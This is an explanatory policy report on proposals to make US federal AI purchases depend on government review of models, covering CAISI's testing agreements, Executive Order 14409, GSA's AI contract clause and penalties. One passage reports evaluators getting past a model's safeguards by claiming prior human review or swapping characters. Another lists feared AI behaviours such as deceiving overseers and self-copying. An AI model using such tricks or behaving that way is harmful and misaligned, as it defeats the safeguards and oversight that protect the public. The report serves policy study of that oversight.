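# Making US federal contracts depend on government review of AI models

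## What the proposal is, and how model review works now

No US law requires AI developers to submit their models to the government for testing. One proposed substitute is for federal agencies to buy AI only from developers that let a government body review their models. In a model review, that body tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, before or after its release. The requirement would be a contract condition, which is a term a company must accept, or a status it must hold, to sell to the federal government.

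Under the proposal, a federal agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs could buy a large language model only if its developer had let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, examine it. A developer that refused would lose the sale, but it would not break the law or be fined, and it could still release the model to everyone else. A developer that neither has nor wants federal customers could ignore the rule.

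Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), proposed a version of this to President Trump in a letter of May 11, 2026. He was responding to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that Reuters, in a story CNA carried the same day, described as able to make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. Under the measures Carson thought the administration could enforce at once, CAISI and its parent agency would write the evaluation methods, agencies would make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation, and developers would report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. In the longer run, he wanted Congress to set up an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

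### Four kinds of condition

Contract conditions of this sort differ in what they demand of the developer and in how many of its models they cover.

An access condition requires the developer to let the government test its models, but does not require any particular result. Suppose CAISI finds that the model offered to Veterans Affairs is good at breaking into hospital networks. Under an access condition, the sale can still go ahead, and the government decides separately how to respond to the finding. A pass condition requires the model to meet a standard in the government's test, so the same finding would stop the sale until the developer fixed the problem. Carson asked for a pass condition in his letter, which says a developer must complete the evaluation and also receive "a greenlight for release."

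In practice, a pass condition requires much more of the government than an access condition. An access condition requires testers and a secure place for them to work. A pass condition also requires a standard, an official with the authority to apply it, and presumably some way for a company to contest a bad result. Carson's first enforcement measure was for CAISI and its parent agency to develop methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats, which is the groundwork such a standard would require.

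The two conditions also differ in which models they cover. A product-level condition covers only the model the government is buying, while a company-level condition covers all of the seller's frontier models (its most capable general-purpose ones), including those the government does not buy. Suppose a company sells Veterans Affairs a modest model for summarizing letters while it trains a far more powerful one for private customers. CAISI would review the more powerful model, which is the likelier source of danger, only under a company-level condition.

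| | Product-level | Company-level |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | CAISI may test the letter summarizer. The result does not affect the sale. | CAISI may test both models. The results do not affect the sale. |
| **Pass** | The letter summarizer must meet the standard. | Both models must meet the standard before the agency can buy the letter summarizer. |

Federal purchasing already has a contract clause for language model products, though it does not cover model review. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, applies the new clause to solicitations from October 19, 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies where a language model is a material feature of what the government is acquiring and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It sets duties on data protection,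 cybersecurity reporting, subcontractors and the system's performance. These duties apply to the system being sold, not to the seller's other models.

In his letter, Carson instead recommended selecting developers for review, not individual models. He reasoned that today's systems get their abilities from a mix of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power behind it, so any threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. His scheme would cover developers that had spent $100 million or more on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned $500 million or more a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. He did not specify whether one failed model would bar its developer from all federal contracts or only from contracts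 for that model, a difference that would matter greatly to a company with a large federal business.

### What a model review consists of

CAISI already does the kind of review that a contract condition would require, by agreement with developers. A developer gives the government's evaluators access to a model, often before its public release, and they test what it can do in a few areas that bear on national security. The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus. The worry in all three is roughly that a model could help someone do harm that they couldn't do, or couldn't do as fast, without it.

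Commercial models have safeguards, which are training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. A tester who meets only refusals learns little about what the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026). In separate tests of the safeguards themselves, evaluators try to talk or trick the finished product into complying. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes an example from the center's earlier work with Anthropic, in which evaluators got around the model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

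Any contract condition would have to specify which version of the model the developer must hand over. If CAISI received only the product as sold, it could look for holes in the safeguards but would learn much less about the model's underlying capabilities.

Evaluators from other agencies may also take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released to the public.

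The testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities. It did not list setting a pass mark as a purpose. In the terms set out above, the present arrangement resembles an access condition with no contract attached. Under a pass condition, CAISI would have to decide whether a model passes, which these agreements do not call for.

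The government can review a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and test it. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The government depends on the developer's consent to review unreleased models and closed models, which stay on the developer's own computers.

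### CAISI and its agreements

The center has had three names in three years. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had too often been used as a cover for regulation and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," MeriTalk reported. In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence," according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and that autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The contract proposal was made under the second name, so it is simplest to keep using CAISI.

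CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The department stressed this when it announced the center's second name. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called the center an independent division of the department, but the same article says that the head of NIST is also the center's acting director. NIST's staff are scientists and engineers who write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. The center's page similarly lists guidelines, voluntary agreements and evaluations as its work, but not inspections or penalties.

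It also has no statute of its own, and SecureWorld describes it as lacking permanent legal standing. A cabinet secretary changed its name and purpose by announcement, and a later secretary could do so again or close it. That is awkward for a body whose test might decide who can sell to the government, and there are also doubts about its budget, staffing and independence.

CAISI's access to unreleased models rests on voluntary agreements. MeriTalk reported that the center announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Those agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements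 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's directives.

Five developers have signed up for model review without being legally required to, which is a good deal of coverage. SecureWorld slightly overstated this when it concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part. Meta was not one of the five, and the White House included it in an August meeting with leading developers about model review. A contract condition would matter most for developers that have not signed, and when one of the five would prefer not to hand over a particular model.

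### Executive Order 14409

Trump opened a second channel for review on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks and fixing software flaws, but section 3 covers model review.

There, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They were also to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt whether "determination" refers to the threshold, the designation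 of each model, or both. Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that one official then sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with the government to choose them. These partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a powerful model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. Under the order's text, the period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well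 before the public gets the model, though press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Whether this also bars a contract condition is a legal question that depends on the president's other powers.

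The order contains no contract condition. In section 2, Trump told CISA to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and he did not make this help conditional on the developer having submitted to review. He also did not name CAISI. He told the agencies in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, so CAISI's role depends on what the director obtains for it.

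The White House went through the finished framework with companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it from unnamed people who attended or received briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that some firms working with open weights could not tell whether they could submit a model.

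On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, among them the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that he might have good reason to withhold parts of it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. The threshold for coverage is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate."

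Anyone drafting a contract condition would therefore have to choose between two kinds of review, or combine them. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of biological, chemical and cyber risks. The framework under the order starts from a secret measure of cyber capability alone. If a condition applied only to covered frontier models, a company could not tell from public documents whether it had to comply and would have to ask. Developers can also easily avoid the framework. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A contract condition could address the first problem, at least for developers that want federal business, but not the other two.

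### How the government buys AI

How far any such condition reaches also depends on who signs the contract, which with AI is often not the developer. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described several ways they acquire it in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). An agency can contract directly with a developer for something the agency has specified. It can order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalog of vendors whose terms GSA has already negotiated. FedScoop reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been added to the schedule. An agency can also get a model through a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their technology to agencies through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services while waiting for FedRAMP accreditation,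 the government's security approval for cloud services. In that case the agency may be paying Microsoft or Amazon for a model that neither company trained. GAO found that some agencies also used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations to develop more advanced capabilities.

Agencies also get AI inside other products, sometimes without asking for it. *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, an unofficial summary of GAO's report, gives two examples. GSA acquired building-management software, and the vendor included a chatbot as a bonus. Veterans Affairs ordered medical software that came with AI built in. GSA's language-model clause excludes such incidental AI, and a review condition with the same exclusion would probably let the building software through without CAISI reviewing the model behind the chatbot.

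## How a contract condition would work, from clause to penalty

A review condition would be a clause in a company's contract. Someone in government would have to write the clause and give it legal force, and a contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, would then have to enforce it. The closest thing to a review condition now in force is GSA's language-model clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which the agency finished writing in 2026.

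### Who writes the term, and in what legal form

The president can start the process with an executive order about what agencies may buy or whom they may deal with. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, turns such orders into detailed instructions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the common rulebook for federal purchasing, and the FAR Council writes its model contract language. Agencies then put that language into their contracts, and can also write their own clauses.

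Trump used this route for an unrelated purpose on March 26, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14398, under which agencies should not do business with contractors whose diversity programs discriminate by race. The FAR Council updated its model text, and GSA (2026) revised its own versions of four parts of the rulebook to match, including the part on contractor qualifications. A president could use the same route to have CAISI review every model the government buys, though whether he may do so without Congress is a separate legal question.

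The legal form of a contract term affects how quickly agencies can adopt it and how long it lasts. A formal rule generally requires the agency to publish a proposal and take public comments. A class deviation, an agency's approved departure from the purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts, is much faster. According to a Department of Commerce memorandum (2025), agencies should issue their deviations within 30 days after the FAR Council releases new model text. An administration could therefore put a review clause in new contracts within weeks of that release, and the next could remove it about as quickly. An agency can also write a term into a single solicitation, its public request for offers, but the term then covers only that purchase.

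GSA has limited freedom to create a review clause on its own. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA's buyers that agencies must minimize regulations that have no basis in a statute or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement and do not match the FAR Council's language. Without a statute or executive order to support the clause, GSA would presumably have to argue that model review is essential to sound procurement. GSA's regulation also covers only GSA's own contracts. The clause would apply to orders that Veterans Affairs places through GSA's catalog, but not necessarily to contracts that Veterans Affairs writes under its own rules.

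OMB has issued two memoranda that bear on AI purchases. GSA's first draft of the clause took the term "American AI Systems" from M-25-22, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links the same memorandum to the clause's rules against vendor lock-in. The other, apparently M-26-04, concerns the "Unbiased AI Principles" that Trump set in Executive Order 14319. Agencies buying language models must require vendors to provide enough information to judge whether a product complies with those principles, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, a post from DataBreaches.Net. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) adds that OMB declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment," a phrase that has consequences under the False Claims Act.

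A term can weaken as it moves down this chain. GSA's first draft set out the president's principles at length and told contractors not to encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers. Several commenters objected, and the final version required little more than "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. If a president ordered model review, agencies could likewise end up requiring only that contractors make reasonable efforts to obtain it.

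### GSA's clause in three versions

GSA published the first version of the clause on March 6, 2026, with a planned update to its catalog, the Multiple Award Schedule. It intended to add the clause to existing schedule contracts through a mass modification, a single change sent to every vendor in the catalog. Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026) reported that vendors would have 60 days to accept or lose their place in the catalog.

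After industry criticism, including of the draft's license for "any lawful Government purpose," GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether a deviation, a formal rule or both would follow, and it drew more than 75 comments. On September 28 GSA chose to start with a deviation, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls the result a final rule in its title, but the formal rulemaking hasn't happened yet.

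| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI capabilities in general, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Any language model that processes government data, except in common commercial products or where its role is incidental | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| **Government testing** | Automated tests at any time, on the government's own benchmarks | Tests without notice, on benchmarks the government need not disclose | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses |
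| **Suspending use** | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| **Upstream suppliers** | The contractor answers for every company that provides the AI, subcontractor or not | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
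| **Legal form** | Draft deviation, tied to a catalog update | Draft published for comment | Class deviation in force from October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow |

The September clause gives the government a right to test, but review by CAISI does not appear in the accounts of the clause by Will, Legal 500, Mondaq, MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* or Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), does not mention CAISI either and gives the testing right to "the Government." An agency might ask CAISI to run the tests, since safety is among the listed subjects and officials can add others, but these accounts describe no requirement to do so.

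GSA's test is also much shallower than a CAISI review. Under the March draft, GSA could run automated benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users," and the contractor had to supply the tools. GSA would therefore be testing the finished product after an agency had bought it. CAISI often tests models before release and with safeguards reduced, so it could find dangerous abilities that GSA's benchmarks would miss.

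The GSA clause is a product-level condition that falls between an access condition and a pass condition. The contractor must allow the test, and no published score decides whether the model passes, but an official who dislikes the result can suspend the model. In comments on the June draft, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks, keep them fixed and give companies time to correct a failure. An outright pass condition would make those requests harder to refuse, because a whole sale could depend on one result, but also harder to grant, because a developer that knows the exact questions in a test of dangerous capabilities can train its model to fail them.

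GSA's clause also covers models that change after the sale. The March draft required a contractor to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the AI systems it had disclosed. If a change weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful, the contractor had to report it within seven days of identifying it. The draft also called for reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days. In September GSA kept the 30-day notice for adding or replacing a model and the seven-day notice for weakened safeguards. The September version also requires a contractor to tell the government within five business days of hearing that an outside provider is retiring a model. These rules require notice, but according to accounts of the clause, no official has to approve a new model before the contractor switches to it.

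### Where the condition takes effect

A condition can stop a company when it makes an offer, when the agency chooses a winner, or while the work is under way.

At the offer stage, the solicitation can state that the agency will consider only models that CAISI has reviewed. The agency then has a simple document to check, and the company knows the rule before it spends money on a bid. GSA could apply the same condition more broadly through its catalog, because a vendor that rejects a mandatory term can lose access to every agency that buys there.

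Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must decide whether the company is "responsible," meaning fit and able to perform. An officer could in theory count a refusal of model review against the company, but this would be a clumsy way to run a review policy. Koses requires officers to give a rejected company written reasons, so that it can correct the problem before the next competition. He also tells them to avoid rejecting a company repeatedly on the same past performance information, because that can amount to a "de facto debarment," a ban imposed without the required procedure. A developer that several officers turned away for refusing review might well make a similar complaint, which an explicit term in the solicitation would avoid.

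During performance, the contractor must keep meeting the condition, and most of GSA's clause works this way. Contracting officers may use the clause in new solicitations or add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration," which normally means that the government gives something in return. GSA also planned to add the clause to its catalog in an update scheduled for November 6. A new review clause would probably spread in the same order, first to new purchases, then to the catalog, and to other existing contracts only where an officer reopened them.

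### What the seller certifies

Section 501.106 of GSA's regulation restricts the obvious way to enforce a review condition, which is to make the seller sign a statement that CAISI has reviewed the model. GSA must not require a certification from a company unless a federal statute on certifications, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. A review clause for GSA would have to satisfy that statute or omit the certification.

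Omitting a certification requirement matters less than it might seem, because the contract can instead include the seller's promise to deliver only reviewed models, and the agency can request a document that CAISI wrote. GSA's clause relies heavily on promises and existing paperwork. The only written certification required in the March draft was that the contractor had deleted the government's data at the end of the contract. In the September version, according to Legal 500, the contractor documents the deletion.

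A document from CAISI would also be better evidence than a seller's signature, because CAISI knows which model it tested, which version it received and whether the developer withheld anything. The seller often knows none of this, especially when it did not build the model.

### Passing the duty to suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the government often run their products on another company's model. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to Veterans Affairs through GSA's catalog. The company uses the model under the provider's standard click-through terms, which it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, it would still have been responsible for the provider's compliance with every part of the clause.

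Contractors complained about this in each round. BSA, a software industry group, wrote that most of the requirements in a draft of the clause "relate to measures controlled by the original LLM developers." CGP (2026), an association of federal contractors, objected in August that most contractors don't own or operate the models.

Federal contracts usually bind suppliers through a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass a term on to them. In June, GSA tried to fit the flow-down to each supplier's role, with what Holland & Knight (2026) described as four companion clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. PilieroMazza (2026) explained that a contractor could show due diligence by either passing the clause down or collecting statements from its suppliers. In September, GSA dropped the four roles. A contractor must now pass duties to subcontractors that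 design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but only to the extent that they handle government data. It must also use "best efforts" to vet them. Nvidia had argued for roughly this arrangement over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

That principle makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but not for one about model review. If a contractor runs a licensed copy of a model on its own servers, the developer never sees any government data, so the September flow-down does not apply to the developer. But only the developer can give CAISI an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. A review clause would have to apply to the model's developer whether or not it handles government data, so drafters could not simply add a paragraph to GSA's clause and rely on the existing flow-down.

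### The penalties

The mildest penalty is to stop using the model. GSA reserved that right in all three versions, and in September it removed the words tying suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency can also decline to pay for a product that does not meet the contract's terms.

The agency can go further and terminate the contract for cause. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The September clause makes the contractor liable for the cost of removing the system after such a termination, up to 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would owe at most $100,000 for removal, in addition to losing the work.

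Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts for a period, and suspension excludes it temporarily while the government investigates. Suspension here applies to the company, not to the use of a model. Under GSA's procedures, officials refer serious contract improprieties and performance failures to a Suspension and Debarment Official. Failures that persist, or that affect more than one contract, may justify considering debarment. The company then has 30 days to respond and can ask to argue its case in person. If it raises a genuine dispute about the facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, GSA must hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination before it can debar the company. A referral from GSA's buying offices must also explain how debarment would affect GSA's own programs. If a frontier developer's models are in use across the government, that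 effect could be a strong reason not to debar it.

These penalties are for companies that break a promise, so they do not apply to a developer that declined review from the start. The harsher ones matter when a developer accepts the condition, collects the money, and then withholds a model or misdescribes what it handed over.

The False Claims Act targets that kind of conduct. It lets the government, or a whistleblower acting for it, recover triple damages for false claims for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose a contractor sent Veterans Affairs ten invoices totaling $400,000 while knowing that CAISI had never seen the model. If a court treated the whole sum as the government's loss, the contractor would owe $1.2 million plus ten penalties. The contractor would surely argue that the tool summarized letters well and that the real loss was much smaller.

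OMB's phrase about compliance being "material" matters because a false statement creates liability under the Act only if it was material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq reasonably warned that the phrase could expose contractors to liability on every noncompliant invoice. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement does not become material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. Courts also consider how the government behaves, so if agencies kept paying for models that they knew CAISI had not reviewed, a contractor could argue that the review was never material. To make the threat credible, an agency would have to enforce the clause in ordinary cases too.

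### An illustration: a review clause in a reseller's contract

The following clause is an invented illustration. It is an access condition at the product level, the least demanding of the four kinds.

Under the clause, a contractor could not deliver a language model until CAISI confirmed in writing that the model's developer had given it the access it needed to review the model. The contractor would have to submit that confirmation with its offer. It would also have to give 30 days' written notice before replacing the model or materially changing the model's capabilities or safeguards, and it could not deliver the changed model until CAISI's confirmation covered it. The contractor would need the developer's written agreement to support the requirements on delivery and model changes. If a confirmation were missing, the government could suspend use of the model, withhold payment for it or terminate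 the contract for cause.

A reseller much like the company in Mondaq's example might offer Veterans Affairs a $400,000 letter-summarizing tool that runs on a model the reseller neither built nor controls. Before bidding, the reseller would have to ask the model's developer for CAISI's confirmation. That document may exist if the developer already has an agreement with CAISI, but the agreement does not prove that CAISI examined this particular model.

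If the developer refuses, the reseller can switch to another model or give up the sale. The developer loses only the fees the reseller would have paid, perhaps a small part of the $400,000. The clause therefore mostly pressures the reseller, which has no power to comply. The developer would feel more pressure if many resellers asked at once, or if it sold to agencies directly.

Paragraph (d) may be the hardest to satisfy, because a large developer has little reason to negotiate special terms with a 200-person customer. CAISI could make compliance easier by publishing a list of the models it has reviewed, which any reseller could check, although it might have to leave out unreleased models. The September GSA clause already lets contractors show diligence in a similar way, using existing assurance materials such as FedRAMP documents.

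**When the developer updates the model.** Five months into the contract, the developer announces that it will retire the model in 14 days and move everyone to a new one. The reseller has only 14 days' warning, so it cannot give the 30 days' notice that paragraph (c) requires and is in breach. GSA's shorter deadline for retired models avoids this problem, and a review clause would need the same allowance.

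The review also takes time. Suppose CAISI receives the new model on the day of the announcement and needs 30 days to review it. The developer withdraws the old model after 14 days, which leaves Veterans Affairs without its tool for 16 days. The developer could prevent the gap by giving CAISI the new model before announcing it, or by keeping the old one running for government customers. Otherwise, the contracting officer would have to allow temporary use of an unreviewed model, and if officers did this routinely, the condition would have little effect.

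The drafters must also decide which changes to a model trigger the clause. Developers adjust models and filters often, so a clause that covered every adjustment would constantly interrupt the service. But a clause that applied only when the model's name changed would miss a large improvement released under the old name. Paragraph (c) covers material changes to capabilities or safeguards, which is a reasonable start, though the reseller would still depend on the developer to report them.

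If the clause is a pass condition, paragraph (a) would require CAISI to confirm that the model meets a named standard. The reseller would carry the risk of a test result it cannot predict or improve. If CAISI found that the updated model was good at attacking hospital networks, Veterans Affairs would have to stop using the letter summarizer, even though summarizing letters does not require that ability. The government might still want this outcome, because the purpose of the condition would be to make the developer fix the model for everybody.

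Disputing the result would also be awkward, because ordinary federal contract law gives the right to bring a claim to the company that signed the contract. That company is the reseller, which has no access to the model's inner workings and may not be allowed to see CAISI's findings. The developer could contest the findings in detail but has no contract with the government. A workable pass condition would need to give the developer its own way to challenge a result.

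**If the clause is company-level**, paragraph (a) would cover all of the developer's frontier models. The reseller cannot honestly promise compliance, because it does not know what the developer is training. It could learn mid-contract that Veterans Affairs was suspending its tool because the developer had withheld an unrelated, unannounced model from CAISI.

Taking the reseller out of the exchange would be more sensible. The developer would deal with CAISI directly, CAISI would tell agencies whether the developer was in good standing, and the contract would require only that the model come from a developer in good standing. Mid-contract updates would then be simpler for the reseller, since the developer's standing would also cover new models. But CAISI would need a way to find out about models that a developer chose not to mention, and a contract clause alone does not provide one.

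The False Claims Act could apply to a developer that lied. Suppose the developer told CAISI that it had handed over all of its models when it had not, and the reseller billed Veterans Affairs in good faith. The reseller would have a strong defense, because the Act punishes only those who act knowingly. The developer might still be liable, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. An employee who knew about the hidden model could bring the case and collect a share of the money recovered.

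## The case for making federal contracts depend on review

Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in Lawfare that a president may lack the legal authority to simply order developers to submit their models for review. The government needs much less authority to decline a purchase as a customer, so contracts appeal to people who want model review to have consequences.

### Carson's letter

Carson made the fullest case for the idea in his letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). He wrote that frontier models were becoming "too consequential for national security to rely on developer discretion alone." He took the developers' new agreements with CAISI as a sign that they were coming to agree.

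He wanted reviewers to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, the administration's reported focus, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He also listed risks that reviewers might add later, including models acting harmfully on their own, deceiving their overseers, copying themselves, automating AI research or manipulating people. These risks are outside CAISI's published focus, so a pass mark for deception would probably take much longer to write than one for cyberattacks.

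Carson's thresholds for coverage, $100 million in training compute or $500 million in AI revenue, resemble the threshold in California's safety reporting rules, according to the Reuters story that CNA carried. He preferred thresholds in dollars because measures of computing power alone miss some of what companies invest in frontier AI, and because he wanted to spare small developers. He cited Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for the idea of selecting developers instead of models. Ball also co-wrote the Lawfare article, so a person can evidently agree with Carson about whom to review and still doubt that the president can compel reviews.

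Carson wanted rules that the administration could enforce immediately, so he proposed that companies lose their federal contracts if their models failed review. Neither of his other two immediate measures, test methods and reporting under the Defense Production Act, would penalize a developer for a dangerous model. Without the contract term, CAISI could find that a model was good at attacking hospital networks, and the developer could release it the next day and keep its federal business.

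The reporting measure would also make it harder for a developer to conceal a dangerous model, a problem that a company-level contract clause cannot solve alone.

Carson was vaguer about who would decide whether a model passed. He wanted CAISI to have at least a technical advisory role until Congress created a dedicated agency. He suggested the national laboratories might help, but he did not name an official who would approve the release.

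Carson wanted Congress to pass a statute because the next president could easily reverse an executive order. His group followed up in August with a blueprint for legislation. The enforcement office he proposed could also refer more serious violations to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Carson also recommended incident reporting, because a review before release does not prevent breaches like the one in April, when unauthorized users gained access to Mythos.

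Carson also worried that officials might abuse the review. Reviewers from an agency that was suing a developer, or was in a contract dispute with it, would have to step aside. Such a conflict was a real possibility, because the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also wanted a public catalog of test methods and findings (with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details), classified reports to Congress, and audits by GAO.

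Carson has ties to Anthropic, one of the companies concerned. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw of Reuters reported that he helps run a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited money) that Anthropic helps fund. Anthropic already lets CAISI test its models, so an access condition would change little for the company. Carson's pass condition would be less convenient, because under it Anthropic could have lost federal contracts over Mythos.

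### Other proposals

A week before Carson's letter, the White House was considering a narrower plan. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of models for security vulnerabilities before federal, state and local governments started using them. Two unnamed sources said the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos appeared. A White House official said talk of executive orders was speculation.

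This plan was product-level, since it covered only models that governments would use. Axios did not report whether a bad result would stop a purchase. The plan also extended to states and cities, which a federal contract clause alone can't cover because they sign their own contracts.

Officials disagreed about how much power a review should have. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. By May 18, even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval, Axios reported. Trump's June order took the weaker approach, with a voluntary framework and no named role for CAISI. While the White House was working on the order, CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI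 strategy is taking shape* (2026).

Three days after Carson's letter, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*. Under the bill, NIST would write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI that agencies use or that contractors operate for them, as well as standards for testing the AI that agencies acquire. Once NIST's director judged a standard ready, it would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make standards for federal information systems binding on agencies. National security systems would be exempt.

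Lieu's bill would also require agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. A House task force that Lieu co-led had concluded that the framework was only a theoretical baseline and "not a standards document," according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. The bill would have NIST write standards that products can be checked against. Contracts could then require a product to meet those standards, but the bill would not require any developer to give CAISI a model.

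The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, came closer to a condition on the whole company. A company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon would have to accept a contract clause on incident reporting that covers every model it develops, trains or hosts, including models it never sells to the military. The company would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying new behavior, such as a jump in hacking ability. The clause does not provide for government tests of the models.

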